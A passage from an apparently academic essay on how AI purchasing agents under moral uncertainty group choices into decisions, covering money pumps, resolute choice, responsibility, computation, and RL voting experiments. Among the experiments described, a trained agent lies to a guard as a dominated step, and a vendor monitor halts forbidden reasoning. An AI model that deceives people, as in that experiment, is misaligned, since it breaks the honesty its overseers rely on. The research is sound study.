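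A sophisticated agent would even pay the broker to go away. If the fee lowered the agent's score by 0.9 points on every theory, paying would be better on all three theories, because the agent expects to end up at −1 otherwise. The broker could then earn the fee without selling any contracts, whereas a resolute agent could refuse all three contracts and pay nothing.

Foresight also only partly protects an agent with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that an agent who reasons backwards can escape the standard money pump but not a newer one with a persistent exploiter. Some philosophers distrust such results because backward induction assumes that the agent would expect to choose rationally later, even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) answers this objection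 with a pump in which backward induction recommends, at every point, a move that ends the series.

The three contracts don't depend on that assumption either, because for each contract, two theories favour signing it whatever the agent expects to do about the others. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also do without it in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, where they argue that an agent that generally prefers known odds to unknown ones, or the reverse, will sometimes give up something it could have kept for free. This is a warning for a designer who wants an agent to avoid options whose moral value depends on credences it can't specify precisely.

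Resolute choice is the version of planning that protects the agent from the broker. It looks strangest at the last contract. Suppose the agent has refused contracts 1 and 2, and the broker offers contract 3. Signing would score −3, +1 and +1 on the three theories, and refusing would score 0 on all of them, so neither option dominates the other. The agent would sign if this were the only contract it had ever been offered, but under its plan it refuses because of two earlier offers it can no longer accept.

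Gustafsson, who thinks lost options shouldn't affect later choices, argues that this view creates a problem for agents without a common scale for comparing the stakes on different theories. In a simple disagreement, such an agent can tell only which theories favour which option and how credible they are, so the natural response is to choose the option with more credence behind it. If lost options don't matter, the agent must respond that way whenever it meets such a disagreement, even in sequences where the combined result is worse on every theory. It therefore has to accept dominated plans, let lost options matter, or compare the stakes after all.

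A defender of resolute choice could say that the past matters because the plan spreads its losses over time. By the time contract 3 arrives, the agent has passed up 2 points on the first theory, which spared the other two theories a loss of 3 points each. Signing now would deny the first theory the same protection. This asymmetry is real, but it gives the agent a reason to refuse only if a theory can build up claims from one choice to the next. Saved votes and forward contracts between theories rely on the same doubtful idea.

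### When beliefs change along the way

Sticking to a plan can also be a mistake if the agent's beliefs change partway through. Suppose the broker offers the contracts in reverse order. The agent refuses contracts 3 and 2, as planned, but then a new argument makes the agent certain that the third theory is false. Both remaining theories favour signing contract 1, which is still to come. If the agent sticks to the plan and refuses it, the result is worse according to both theories than if it had signed.

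The plan should have had an exception for the case where the agent becomes certain that the third theory is false. An agent that thought of this possibility at the start could have included the exception without making the plan worse according to any theory, even the third. If the third theory is true, an agent with coherent credences will never become certain that it is false, so the exception will never apply.

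Smaller changes of mind are harder to deal with, as Gustafsson's longer case shows. A safe option scores 6 on each of two theories. A risky option scores 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and a coin toss decides which theory gives it the 7. Before the toss, as in his shorter case, a new argument raises the agent's credence in one of the theories from 0.5 to, say, 0.6. An agent that follows My favourite theory then takes the risky option whenever that option scores 7 on the theory it now favours.

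Whichever theory is true, the agent averages 6.5 on that theory when the argument supports it and 3.5 when it doesn't. Its expected score is therefore 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3, compared with 6 for always taking the safe option. So a plan with an exception for every change of mind is dominated again, but with no exceptions the agent ignores moral evidence.

One compromise would be for the agent to abandon a plan only if every theory in which it still has any credence favours doing so. The agent would then sign contract 1 after ruling out the third theory. In Gustafsson's case it would keep to the safe option, because the less favoured theory would always rank the risky option lower. But the third theory could still block contract 1 even if the agent's credence in it were only 1 per cent.

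An agent that uses MEC on a fixed scale handles both cases without a plan. With credence 0.01 in the third theory, contract 1 has an expected score of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96, so the agent signs. In Gustafsson's case, the risky option has an expected score of at most 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6, so the agent takes the safe option, which scores 6. The agent can respond to each small change in its beliefs because the scale determines how much that change affects the expected scores.

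### What a certain loss proves

A dominated result is strong evidence against the way an agent decides, because we can criticize it without appealing to anyone else's values or comparing one theory with another. After the broker's three contracts, the agent can't justify its choices as following the theory it found most credible or as balancing its theories, since refusing all three would have been better on every theory. Jenny can't justify her pair of coin tosses in these ways either, because they were worse in expectation on both of her theories.

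The agent could avoid the loss either by changing its rule to MEC on a fixed scale or by keeping range normalisation and applying it to all three contracts together, so the loss doesn't show which part of its method is at fault. Each choice may also have been reasonable on its own. Rabin and Weizsäcker draw the same lesson about money, where someone's choices can each satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and still add up to a combination that no reasonable person would want.

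How much such arguments prove is disputed. Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend most of the axioms of expected utility theory, and lists three standard objections to them: that foresight protects an agent, that resolute choice does, and that the arguments prove too much. The third objection has some force here. If three people owned the café chain together, each certain of a different one of the three theories, and voted on the broker's contracts, they would sign all three and each end up at −1. None of them would be irrational, but their procedure would be bad, and they may have no way of agreeing on a better one.

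An agent that decides piece by piece resembles these owners, but it has less of an excuse. The owners want different things, and each might refuse to give up a vote. The agent's decisions all start from the same credences in the same theories, so it can consider the contracts together without needing anyone's agreement. It has a better excuse when it couldn't have known that more contracts were coming.

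Rabinowicz questions whether exploitability must be a sign of irrationality, and compares cyclic preferences with a case about belief. If someone expects their credences to change in a way they don't now endorse, a bookmaker can be certain to win money from them by betting with them before and after the change. A bookmaker could do this to a person who knows that they will be drunk and overconfident tonight, even though that expectation is perfectly sensible.

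Being safe from exploitation proves even less. An agent that follows My favourite theory with fixed credences signs the two contracts that its favourite theory recommends and loses 2 points according to each of the other theories, but the broker can't lead it into a dominated plan. An agent that is certain hens don't matter is just as safe. MEC is safe because it keeps one exchange rate, and the broker couldn't pump it even if its designer had picked that rate at random. Gustafsson argues that even with a universal scale of moral value, an agent wouldn't know which rate is right. Two versions of utilitarianism could rank all options in the same order while one assigns twice as much value to everything as the other, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to believe one version over the other.

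## Principles for drawing the boundary

An agent can turn down the broker's three contracts as a package only if it can tell that they belong together and that Thursday's coffee order doesn't belong with them. How the agent groups its choices hardly matters for MEC with a fixed scale if the choices are separable, but a designer who uses bargaining, voting, range normalisation or a limit on risk has to decide how to group them. There are at least six principles to choose from.

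### Deciding over everything

On the widest principle, the agent makes a single decision about a complete plan for everything it will ever do. The argument for this is that any smaller boundary leaves out some of the agent's choices. The agent avoids the losses in the earlier examples, from Jenny's coin tosses to the broker's contracts, if it decides on all the relevant choices together and sticks to its decision. The widest principle also removes the need to justify drawing the boundary in one place rather than another.

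Choosing a complete plan is difficult because there are so many to compare. Forty yes-or-no purchases allow about 1.1 trillion combinations (2⁴⁰), even without contingencies. Lloyd replies that simpler procedures could approximate the complete plan, but this doesn't help much with bargaining, because its answers in smaller models may be far from its answer in the largest one.

An agent may also start the best plan and not finish it. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) discusses a professor who is invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, but he believes that if he accepted, he would put off the work and never deliver, which would be worse than declining. He therefore has good reason not to take the first step of the best complete plan.

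The purchasing agent could make the same mistake. Suppose its best plan for the coming month is to buy cheap eggs for two weeks, to build up savings, and then humane eggs for two weeks. If the vendor clears the agent's memory every Sunday and the agent makes a new monthly plan every Monday, it will always be in the first week of its plan and will never buy humane eggs. The natural fix is to count only plans the agent would carry out.

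### Deciding over the plans one can decide on now

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a repair of this kind, which they call decisionism, in reply to the charge that any boundary smaller than a whole life is arbitrary. They argue that a rule for moral uncertainty is meant for someone deciding what to do, so her options should be the plans of action she can decide on at that moment. No ordinary person can decide now on a plan for the rest of her life, but almost anyone in Jenny's position could decide on any of her four combinations. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something, and describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic".

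The idea comes from Hedden, who sets three conditions on an agent's options. She must be able to take them, must believe that she can, and must have the same options as anyone else with the same beliefs and desires. Suppose two hikers with identical beliefs and desires reach a fast-flowing creek, and only one is strong enough to cross. Crossing can't be an option for both, because one would fail. If it were an option for only one, what they ought to do could differ, and neither could know which hiker she was. But both can decide to cross. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are her possible decisions. On one account he considers, Michael Bratman's, a person can decide to do anything unless she believes that the decision would be ineffective. The professor therefore can't decide to accept and write, and should decline.

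Under this approach, the agent has only one set of options at any moment. That set includes decisions of every size, so nobody has to specify whether the unit of decision is the carton or the month.

Hedden's conditions are disputed. *Options must be external* (2020) challenges them with Frankfurt cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon will strike someone down if she is about to make a particular decision. It argues that because such a demon is always possible, the conditions together imply that nobody ever has any options, and that options must therefore depend partly on facts outside the agent's mind. Hedden had already replied to this kind of objection that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whom a demon is about to interrupt. A software agent could face a real version of the demon if its vendor ran a monitor that halts it whenever its reasoning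 heads towards a forbidden purchase. *What Are Our Options?* starts from the same worry, that the best option depends on how broadly one construes the options, but offers a rival account in which options are actions, or sets of actions, that an agent can "scrupulously" secure.

Kaczmarek and colleagues have human beings in mind, whose ability to plan changes little, but an AI agent's can change with every release. Suppose the vendor releases three versions of the agent that bargained over milk, eggs and chicken. The first can decide on only one purchase at a time, the second on milk and eggs together, and the third on all three. The chance that the agent buys cheap eggs falls from 50 per cent to zero with the first upgrade and rises to 20 per cent with the second, though the rule, the credences and the prices stay the same. In the altered version of Jenny's case, an upgrade would turn a coin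 toss into a certain killing. In both cases, testing the old version would teach the vendor little about the new one.

A defender can say that people also act differently when they get better at planning, and that this is usually welcome. In this case, the third version does at least as well as the first according to both theories. This is a fair reply to the charge that the change is irrational, but it doesn't help a client predict what the agent will buy after the next update.

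Kaczmarek and colleagues claim that nobody can plan a whole life, except people who know they are about to die. A copy that the vendor starts for one basket and shuts down at the checkout is always in that position. For such a copy, decisionism and the whole-life plan may be equivalent.

Decisionism also needs a rule for when an agent may reopen a decision. Suppose the second version decides on cheap milk and humane eggs, which gains 12 points on the cost theory and 10 on the welfare theory. It buys the milk, then reconsiders. Only the eggs are left to decide, so it tosses a coin for them. The expected gains become 17 on the cost theory and 5 on the welfare theory, and that 5 is less than the 6 expected on the welfare theory from two separate coin tosses.

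Hedden accepts results of this kind. In an example he takes from Parfit, a young left-wing Russian nobleman will inherit $100,000 at 60, when he will be right-wing. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be free to give the other $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he can't control his later self, each choice makes sense when he makes it, but the donations cancel out. Hedden compares the two selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who do badly together although neither is irrational. He holds that options are decisions, so a sequence of actions can't itself be rational or irrational.

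A nobleman who believed he could bind his later self would have one more option, and ought to decide to give early and not late. So the agent's boundary depends partly on whether it believes it will follow through on its plans. A designer could widen the boundary by telling the agent, truthfully, that later steps will read and follow the plan it writes down.

### Cutting where the theories see separate choices

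Another principle puts two choices in separate decisions if every moral theory in which the agent has some credence treats them as separable, and in the same decision otherwise. The boundary then depends on how the theories evaluate the choices rather than on the layout of a catalogue. Under MEC with a fixed scale, dividing the choices this way loses no expected choiceworthiness, provided they don't also compete for the same budget.

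Moral theories can differ on which choices are separable. Suppose the agent has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which fairness depends on the agent's whole record of spending. If the principle allows choices to be separated only when they are separable on every theory, that one theory is enough to make all the agent's purchases a single decision, and the agent must return to the whole-life plan. If a majority of credence is enough, the agent will ignore an interaction between choices even when it is enormous according to some minority theory.

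MEC allows something in between. Suppose the expected choiceworthiness of a pair of options x and y is a separable part plus p × I(x, y), where p is the credence in the one theory on which the choices interact, and I(x, y) is the size of that interaction. Let K be the difference between the highest and lowest values of I. An agent that ignores the interaction picks the pair with the best separable part. Another pair can beat it only on the interaction, so the agent loses at most p × K in expected choiceworthiness.

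For the two coffee cooperatives, the limit on the loss was 0.5 × 6 = 3 points, and the actual loss was 2. With a credence of 0.01, the limit would be 0.06 points, and the agent could sensibly decide on the orders separately if considering them together took effort worth more than that.

Interactions can also form chains, which could make everything part of one decision even when few choices interact directly. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, gives the example of a consumer choosing where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. The sunscreen and coat choices don't affect each other, but both depend on the location. The consumer can work out the best choice of sunscreen and of coat separately for each possible location, then choose where to live, without comparing every combination of the three. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

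The principle has a worse problem with bargaining rules. An agent following it would decide on milk and eggs separately, although deciding on them together was better on both theories. A version for bargaining would have to separate choices only where no trade between the theories is possible, as with the eggs and the chicken. But the agent has to consider the choices together to find out whether a trade is possible. The principle is most reliable for MEC, where it mainly saves computing time.

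### Cutting where responsibility lies

Thoma starts with the people the agent works for, whom these principles leave out. An artificial agent that can't itself bear moral responsibility acts as a moral proxy, making decisions on behalf of human beings. It could represent what she calls a low-level agent, such as its user or the person who would otherwise have made the choice, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control the choices of many artificial agents at once. Her "moral proxy problem" is the question of which it should represent. The answer affects the boundary, because a café owner's decision covers her own orders, while the vendor's covers the orders of every copy of the agent.

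The two perspectives often agree when users' choices affect one another. If every owner of a self-driving car can choose its ethics settings, all of them may choose a selfish setting and end up worse off than if everyone had an altruistic one, so each has reason to accept a common setting. But in Thoma's cases about risk, one agent's actions don't affect the others. A cautious user gains nothing from a common, risk-neutral setting and wouldn't endorse it.

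Thoma gives several arguments for the low-level answer. If only users can be held responsible for what their agents do, it seems unfair to blame them for choices that make sense only as part of a policy for thousands of cases. Where reasonable people disagree, a company or government can stay neutral by letting individuals decide some questions, for instance through adjustable settings. Users are also closer to any harm, since they choose to deploy the agent, may watch what happens and have to live with the memory. Thoma also considers a proposal to program agents with the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable when the user's own attitude is unknown.

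On the other side, designers do face the combined choice, and Thoma thinks it would be hard for them to ignore results that will almost certainly be worse overall. She also takes an argument from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. Whether a particular car ever ends up in a dangerous situation is largely a matter of chance, so it seems unfair to blame its owner and not the owners of identical cars that never did. But the high-level answer gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and it produces some choices that most people would reject on reflection.

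Thoma argues that an agent can't be a proxy for both its designers and its users when it structures a decision, because the two perspectives can require different programming. Even if designers and users negotiated, they would first have to settle which decision they were negotiating about. She therefore doubts the popular view that they share responsibility for what the agent does.

Her strongest argument for the high-level answer applies only partly to moral uncertainty, because a moral risk that all the copies share doesn't average out. A vendor that wants to treat all its copies' choices as one decision will often need another reason.

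The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, whom Thoma cites, uses the term "identity design" for the question of where one artificial agent ends and another begins. He thinks the answer depends at least partly on whether we want each user to have a separate agent or would accept larger agents that represent many people. A thousand copies of the same software could count as a thousand agents or as one agent with a thousand conversations. The software need not determine which, so appealing to "the agent's own choices" doesn't determine where to draw the boundary.

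Where the boundary is drawn can change what each client gets, as a hypothetical case shows. Two cafés use copies of the purchasing agent, which bargains between a cost theory and a welfare theory with credence 0.5 each. At the first café, buying cheap eggs gains 1 point on the cost theory, and buying humane eggs gains 10 on the welfare theory. At the second, cheap eggs gain 10 on the cost theory and humane eggs gain 1 on the welfare theory. If each copy decides only for its own café, it tosses a coin, and the expected total across both cafés is 5.5 points on each theory. If the vendor treats the two orders as one decision, the first café always buys humane eggs and the second always buys cheap ones, for a total of 10 points on each theory.

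The owner of the first café could reasonably object that she pays the higher price every time so that a business she has never heard of doesn't have to. A defender of the responsibility principle would keep the two orders apart and accept the lower scores, arguing that nobody responsible for only one café chose the combined result. That defence is plausible if the clients are separate businesses, but much weaker if one person owns both cafés or if the vendor has already made a public promise about its purchases as a whole.

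### Cutting where computation forces it

Agents might also narrow their decisions because they can't compute the answer to anything larger. Camara proves a result that seems to support this. It concerns an agent choosing among gambles with many components, such as the incomes from many investments, and it rests on these assumptions:

- The agent's choices maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function.
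- The components are interchangeable, so swapping the incomes from two investments makes no difference.
- The agent can face any choice between two gambles, and any set of choices in which it may pick each component independently.
- A standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, could make the choices in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description.
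- P ≠ NP. This is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly.

Under these assumptions, the utility function must be a sum of separate terms, one for each component. The agent therefore behaves as if it bracketed narrowly. If it cares only about total income, it must be risk-neutral.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a set of choices. The puzzle has many true-or-false variables and many clauses, each of which holds if at least one of two statements about the variables is correct. For each variable, the agent chooses between a "true" gamble and a "false" gamble. A random draw picks one clause, and a gamble pays 1 if setting its variable that way makes the clause hold, and otherwise 0. The agent values a bundle of gambles only at its best component, so the bundle is worth 1 if the clause holds and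 0 if it doesn't. Maximising expected utility therefore means making as many clauses hold as possible. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for every puzzle, and if P ≠ NP there isn't one.

If we drop the assumption that components are interchangeable and replace P ≠ NP with a stronger conjecture, the agent must behave as if it used dynamic choice bracketing. This allows some choices to interact, but only sparsely.

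The argument for dividing choices where computational limits require it is that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. But Camara's result concerns how computing time grows across all possible menus. It implies nothing about a single menu, since an algorithm could store the best answer to that one, so it doesn't show where to divide the choices. An agent with forty purchases to make may be able to consider them together without difficulty.

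Some large decisions are also easy to compute. Suppose an agent uses the Nash bargaining rule with two theories that disagree on a known list of separable two-way purchases, with each theory's worst score as the fallback and lotteries allowed. It can settle even a million purchases by sorting them by the ratio of one theory's stake to the other's, then following the first theory on those at one end and the second theory on those at the other, with a lottery on at most one purchase where the two groups meet.

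When an agent cannot find the best answer, narrowing the decision may be the wrong response. Camara describes someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each of two fruits, she chooses whether to receive it if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and the same coin flip decides both. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees her a piece of fruit. If she considers each fruit alone, heads and tails look equally good, so she may choose heads for both and get nothing half the time.

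Camara proves that the problem is much worse than this for many objectives. If a fast procedure's choices maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, the procedure can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result, however small. Other fast procedures can guarantee at least half, but their choices don't maximise the expected value of anything. An agent that uses one of these procedures does well by its own objective but violates the axioms that philosophers defend with money pumps.

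In *Tractable Choice*, Camara responds to the objection that this kind of analysis considers only the hardest cases. If an algorithm takes a minute for 99 per cent of problems and a year for the rest, one could stop it after a minute and pick something reasonable. Camara agrees that this may be sensible, but replies that the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. A designer needn't require that, and so has less reason to narrow the agent's decisions than the theorem suggests.

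The principle is also open to manipulation, because the same offer can be easy or hard to evaluate depending on how it is described. In another of Camara's examples, a holding company could state each subsidiary's earnings plainly, or could say that profits will be high if a certain routing puzzle has a short enough solution. A supplier that wanted an agent to judge its contracts one at a time could describe them in the second way.

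### One policy for situations the agent can't tell apart

If two copies of an agent have the same instructions and see the same order, neither can decide to act differently from the other, except by chance. Under the last principle, the agent therefore chooses one policy for all the situations it can't tell apart. Some developers' published guidance already takes this approach. In Thoma's cases about repeated risks, the designer must similarly choose the same response every time. Hedden's conditions on options also support the principle, since they require agents with the same beliefs and desires to have the same options.

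This doesn't change the answer under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) with a fixed scale when the situations are separable. It can change the answer under a limit on the chance of wrongdoing, because the agent then has to add up the risks of all the orders that look the same.

The principle can also leave an agent worse off than it needs to be. Suppose two copies without shared memory each place one of the two coffee orders, with credence 0.5 in the cost theory and 0.5 in the fairness theory. If both always buy from the cheaper cooperative, the pair of orders scores 0. The copies can do better by randomising. If each buys from the more expensive cooperative with probability q, the expected score is

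0.5 × 6 × 2q(1 − q) − 0.5 × 2 × 2q = 4q − 6q²

This is highest, at about 0.67, when q is one third. But if the orders carry serial numbers, the designer can send odd-numbered orders to one cooperative and even-numbered ones to the other, which scores 2.

The serial number has no moral significance, but it makes every order distinguishable from every other, so the principle, taken literally, no longer groups any orders. It is better to read the principle as a minimum, so that the agent has to decide together on situations it can't tell apart and may decide together on more. Ignoring distinctions that matter to no moral theory would be another solution, but it would discard the serial numbers just when they were useful.

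That minimum shrinks as agents become more capable, because they can notice more differences between situations and so fewer situations need to share a policy. Under decisionism, the boundary expands instead, because more capable agents can decide on larger plans.

### Comparing the principles

A good boundary should be usable in practice and stay the same when someone merely relabels or rearranges the same choices. It should also keep the agent from choosing dominated plans, and let the people affected see whose decision it was and object to it.

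| Boundary | Usable in practice | Stable when redescribed | Resistant to exploitation | Answerable to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent keeps to its plan | Poorly; a distant part of the plan can excuse any act |
| Plans the agent can decide on now | Yes | Mostly, but it shifts with capability | Only for offers it foresees and decisions it doesn't reopen | Poorly; clients can't see how large a plan it considered |
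| Separable choices | If the designer knows the theories well | Yes | With MEC on a fixed scale, but not with bargaining or voting | Partly; it gives a moral reason for each grouping |
| Responsibility | Where it is clear who is responsible | Yes, unless someone reorganises the accounts | Not across clients | Yes |
| Computation | Yes | No | No | Poorly |
| Situations the agent can't tell apart | Yes | No; a serial number can change it | Only among cases that look alike | Partly; the vendor can publish the policy |

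The last two tests can conflict. Suppose the broker offers its three contracts to three different cafés, each with its own copy of an agent that takes a vote among the theories. If the boundary is drawn around each client, each copy signs, and the total is −1 on every theory. If it is drawn around the vendor, the copies refuse all three contracts, and the total is 0. But then each café loses a contract that two of the three theories favoured, because the broker also made offers to the other cafés. No boundary both prevents the loss and leaves each client's decision to that client's own circumstances. Changing the rule to MEC with a fixed scale would do both, but that requires a defensible exchange rate between the theories.

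In other cases, the principles fit together better if they are used for different purposes. The situations an agent can't tell apart determine the smallest possible boundary, and responsibility determines the largest acceptable one. Between these limits, a designer can divide separable choices if the rule is MEC, or keep choices together if the rule is bargaining, as far as the agent can choose and carry out the resulting plans.

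Sometimes an agent has to treat choices as one decision when they should be separate. Suppose one café owner wants humane eggs whatever they cost, another wants the cheapest, and their orders reach the agent without the client's name. The agent can't tell the orders apart, so it must treat both owners alike, even though each is responsible only for her own café. No principle for drawing boundaries can fix this, but the vendor can by adding the client's name to each order.

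## Decision boundaries in deployed AI agents

Engineering details set many of the decision boundaries in working AI agents. For example, if a vendor's data omits the client's name, the agent has to treat alike any orders that it could tell apart only by client. An agent built on a language model typically runs in a loop. Software sends the model its instructions and a record of the work so far, the model replies with an action such as a search or a purchase, and the software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Six features of such a system affect which choices the agent can evaluate together.

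| Feature | Effect on the boundary | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | The model picks one action per reply, so it may judge each action alone | A side effect of the loop, unless the designer asks for a plan first |
| Context window (the most text the model can take in at once) | Older choices drop out, or survive only in a summary | A side effect of computing costs and of how the software summarises |
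| Task | Plans, budgets and running totals start afresh with each task | The client's wording, or a ticketing system |
| Memory between sessions | Earlier choices can affect later ones | The designer's choice, usually made for convenience |
| Delegation to sub-agents | Each sub-agent sees only its own part of the work | The designer's choice or the agent's own, usually made for speed |
| Many copies of one model | Copies that see the same order act alike, so each reply is in effect a policy | A side effect of selling one model to many clients |

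These features limit where the boundary can fall but don't fully determine it. An agent with twenty earlier orders in its context window can still judge the twenty-first alone, but it can't weigh a choice it has no record of. If the software shortens the record of a bargain over milk and eggs to "milk ordered, eggs outstanding", the agent will decide about the eggs without accounting for the welfare theory's concession on the milk.

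Delegation can cause the same problem. A manager agent that assigns milk to one sub-agent and eggs to another recreates the grouping by product that led to buying everything cheap under range normalisation. Assigning each sub-agent a day's shopping avoids this. When the manager decides how to delegate while it works, two runs with identical orders can have different decision boundaries.

One product can also contain several decision boundaries. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibility for a user's goals, follow rules the user sets, and go through a separate check before they act. The goal covers many choices over time, while a check of this kind examines the agent's next action. It is well suited to catching a forbidden act, but it would need a running total to detect small harms that add up.

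### Votes within an episode

Language-model agents don't usually calculate with explicit credences, but researchers have built simpler agents that do. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes the best-known attempt. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. It practises in separate runs of a task, called episodes.

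Their first method, Nash voting, treats each moral theory as a separate learner with its own budget of votes. (It takes its name from the Nash equilibrium and isn't the Nash bargaining rule.) At every step, each theory votes for or against each available action, the program weights the votes by credence, and the agent performs the action with the highest total. Voting uses up a theory's budget, which refills only when a new episode begins. The agent therefore chooses an action at every step, but the budget limits each theory's total influence over the whole episode.

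Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory scores doing nothing at −X and diverting at −1. A deontological theory, which counts only harms the agent causes, scores them at 0 and −1. When an episode contained one such problem, the agent always followed the theory with more credence, even if X was large and the difference in credence was tiny. There was no later decision to save votes for, so both theories used all their votes on this one.

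The result changed when an episode contained two trolley problems and the second X was unknown during the first. The agent's first choice then depended to some extent on the first X, because a theory with little at stake could save votes for the second problem. The designers had moved the end of the episode but kept the first trolley problem the same, so this is direct evidence that the boundary can change what a trained agent does. However, the evidence comes from a toy setting with two theories and one training run per variant, and some runs were unstable.

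Their second method, variance voting, bases each theory's votes on its actual scores, divided by a measure of how much those scores vary, so theories can't save votes. The method averages the variance over all the states the agent meets, and X ranged from 1 to 10 in training, so the scale is the same for every trolley. In a simplified one-step version, worked out here for illustration, a utilitarian point is worth about 0.19 deontological points, and an agent with equal credences diverts the trolley if X is above 6.2.

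That scale still depends on what else the environment contains. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose this option, but it no longer diverted the trolley in many cases where it previously would have. In the simplified version, the option lowers the value of a utilitarian point to about 0.03 deontological points, so X would have to exceed 32. Sharing a scale across episodes therefore removes one boundary effect, but the agent's choices still depend on which options the designer includes.

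In another experiment, the agent could stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, but first had to lie to a guard. The lie made no difference under the utilitarian theory. Under the deontological theory it was bad, and the push was much worse. With a standard training method, the agent often told the lie and then didn't push. This plan was dominated by doing nothing, because it was worse under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. The method had trained each theory's learner as if that theory would control every later step, so the utilitarian learner voted for the lie as a step toward the push, then lost the vote on the push. Training each learner to predict what the combined agent would do almost eliminated the problem.

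Random voting did no better in their analysis, because small chances of disaster build up over repeated draws, as they did in the lotteries over pushing George. A single draw before deployment would limit the risk, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that many teams will deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and that every change in credences seems to require a new draw.

### Judging whole policies

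More recent work evaluates policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each state, rather than individual steps. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that most existing machine ethics systems pick whichever action looks best immediately. Their main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin two hours before his next delivery. He can wait, with a 60 per cent chance of dying each hour, or take insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself.

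If each death counts as −10, waiting scores −6 for the first hour alone. Hal has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving both hours, so waiting through both scores −8.4. Taking the insulin scores −5, though it may violate a duty not to steal. Kolker and colleagues' method checks, for each possible outcome, whether another policy would in hindsight have been less likely to violate a theory. It chooses the policy with the lowest probability of such regret. The method uses a ranking of the theories, with ties allowed, instead of credences.

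This widens the decision boundary to the whole episode but assumes that moral worth adds up from step to step. A theory on which fairness depends on the pattern of orders would fit only if the designer included that pattern in the description of each state. The method also excludes random policies, because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions, so it couldn't choose randomly between theories as the bargaining agent does.

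*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) explains how RL-based agents can apply moral terms at two levels. An action is locally bad if its own reward is negative, but it can still be globally good if it belongs to the policy with the highest total reward. The paper treats this policy as the most natural standard for what the agent ought to do. That is reasonable for goals whose values can be added together, but it gives prohibitions very little protection, because a lie counts as right if the best policy begins with one.

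Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss an earlier system by Noothigattu and colleagues that plays Pac-Man. One policy maximises points, another learns from demonstrations in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts, and a third component chooses between them at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the second policy mixes game rewards with moral penalties, so no part of the system represents morality separately. Switching at every moment also creates the same danger as in the guard experiment, because the agent could take the first step of one policy and the second step of the other.

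### A choice that every theory opposes

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that an agent's credences should change with its circumstances. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can deal with the fire in only one of two rooms. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient.

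In one version, the robot has credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which applies moral rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories score the left room higher. But the robot has little computing power, so its predictions are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the robot's credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever that theory's verdict on a room rests on prediction. This applies to every verdict except the two-level theory's verdict on the right room, which rests on a simple rule to save lives. They then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1.

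| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories prefer the left. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate unanimity in this way whenever context can freely shift the credences for each action, as it can under both adjustment methods they study. They don't regard this as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

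The comparison explains the reversal but doesn't justify acting on it, because the robot weighed the two rooms with different credences. If it used the same credences for both rooms, left would win, by 2.2 to 1.2 with the left room's credences and by 3.61 to 2.61 with the right room's. An unreliable prediction is also a reason to doubt the score based on it, rather than the theory that uses the score. A robot that doubts the blockade will last could lower the value it expects from the insulin. With enough doubt, the theories themselves would favour the patient, and unanimity would hold.

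Credences that vary by action also make the robot's choice depend on where it draws the boundary between decisions. In a constructed extension of the example, the robot must also choose which of two corridors to ventilate, and judging either corridor requires unreliable predictions under both theories. If the robot treats the room and the corridor as one decision, and counts a plan as only as reliable as its least reliable part, every plan gets a factor of 0.1 on both theories. The credences then return to 0.6 and 0.4 for every plan, and the robot goes to the left room, so including the separable ventilation choice changes whom it rescues.

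### What developers tell their models

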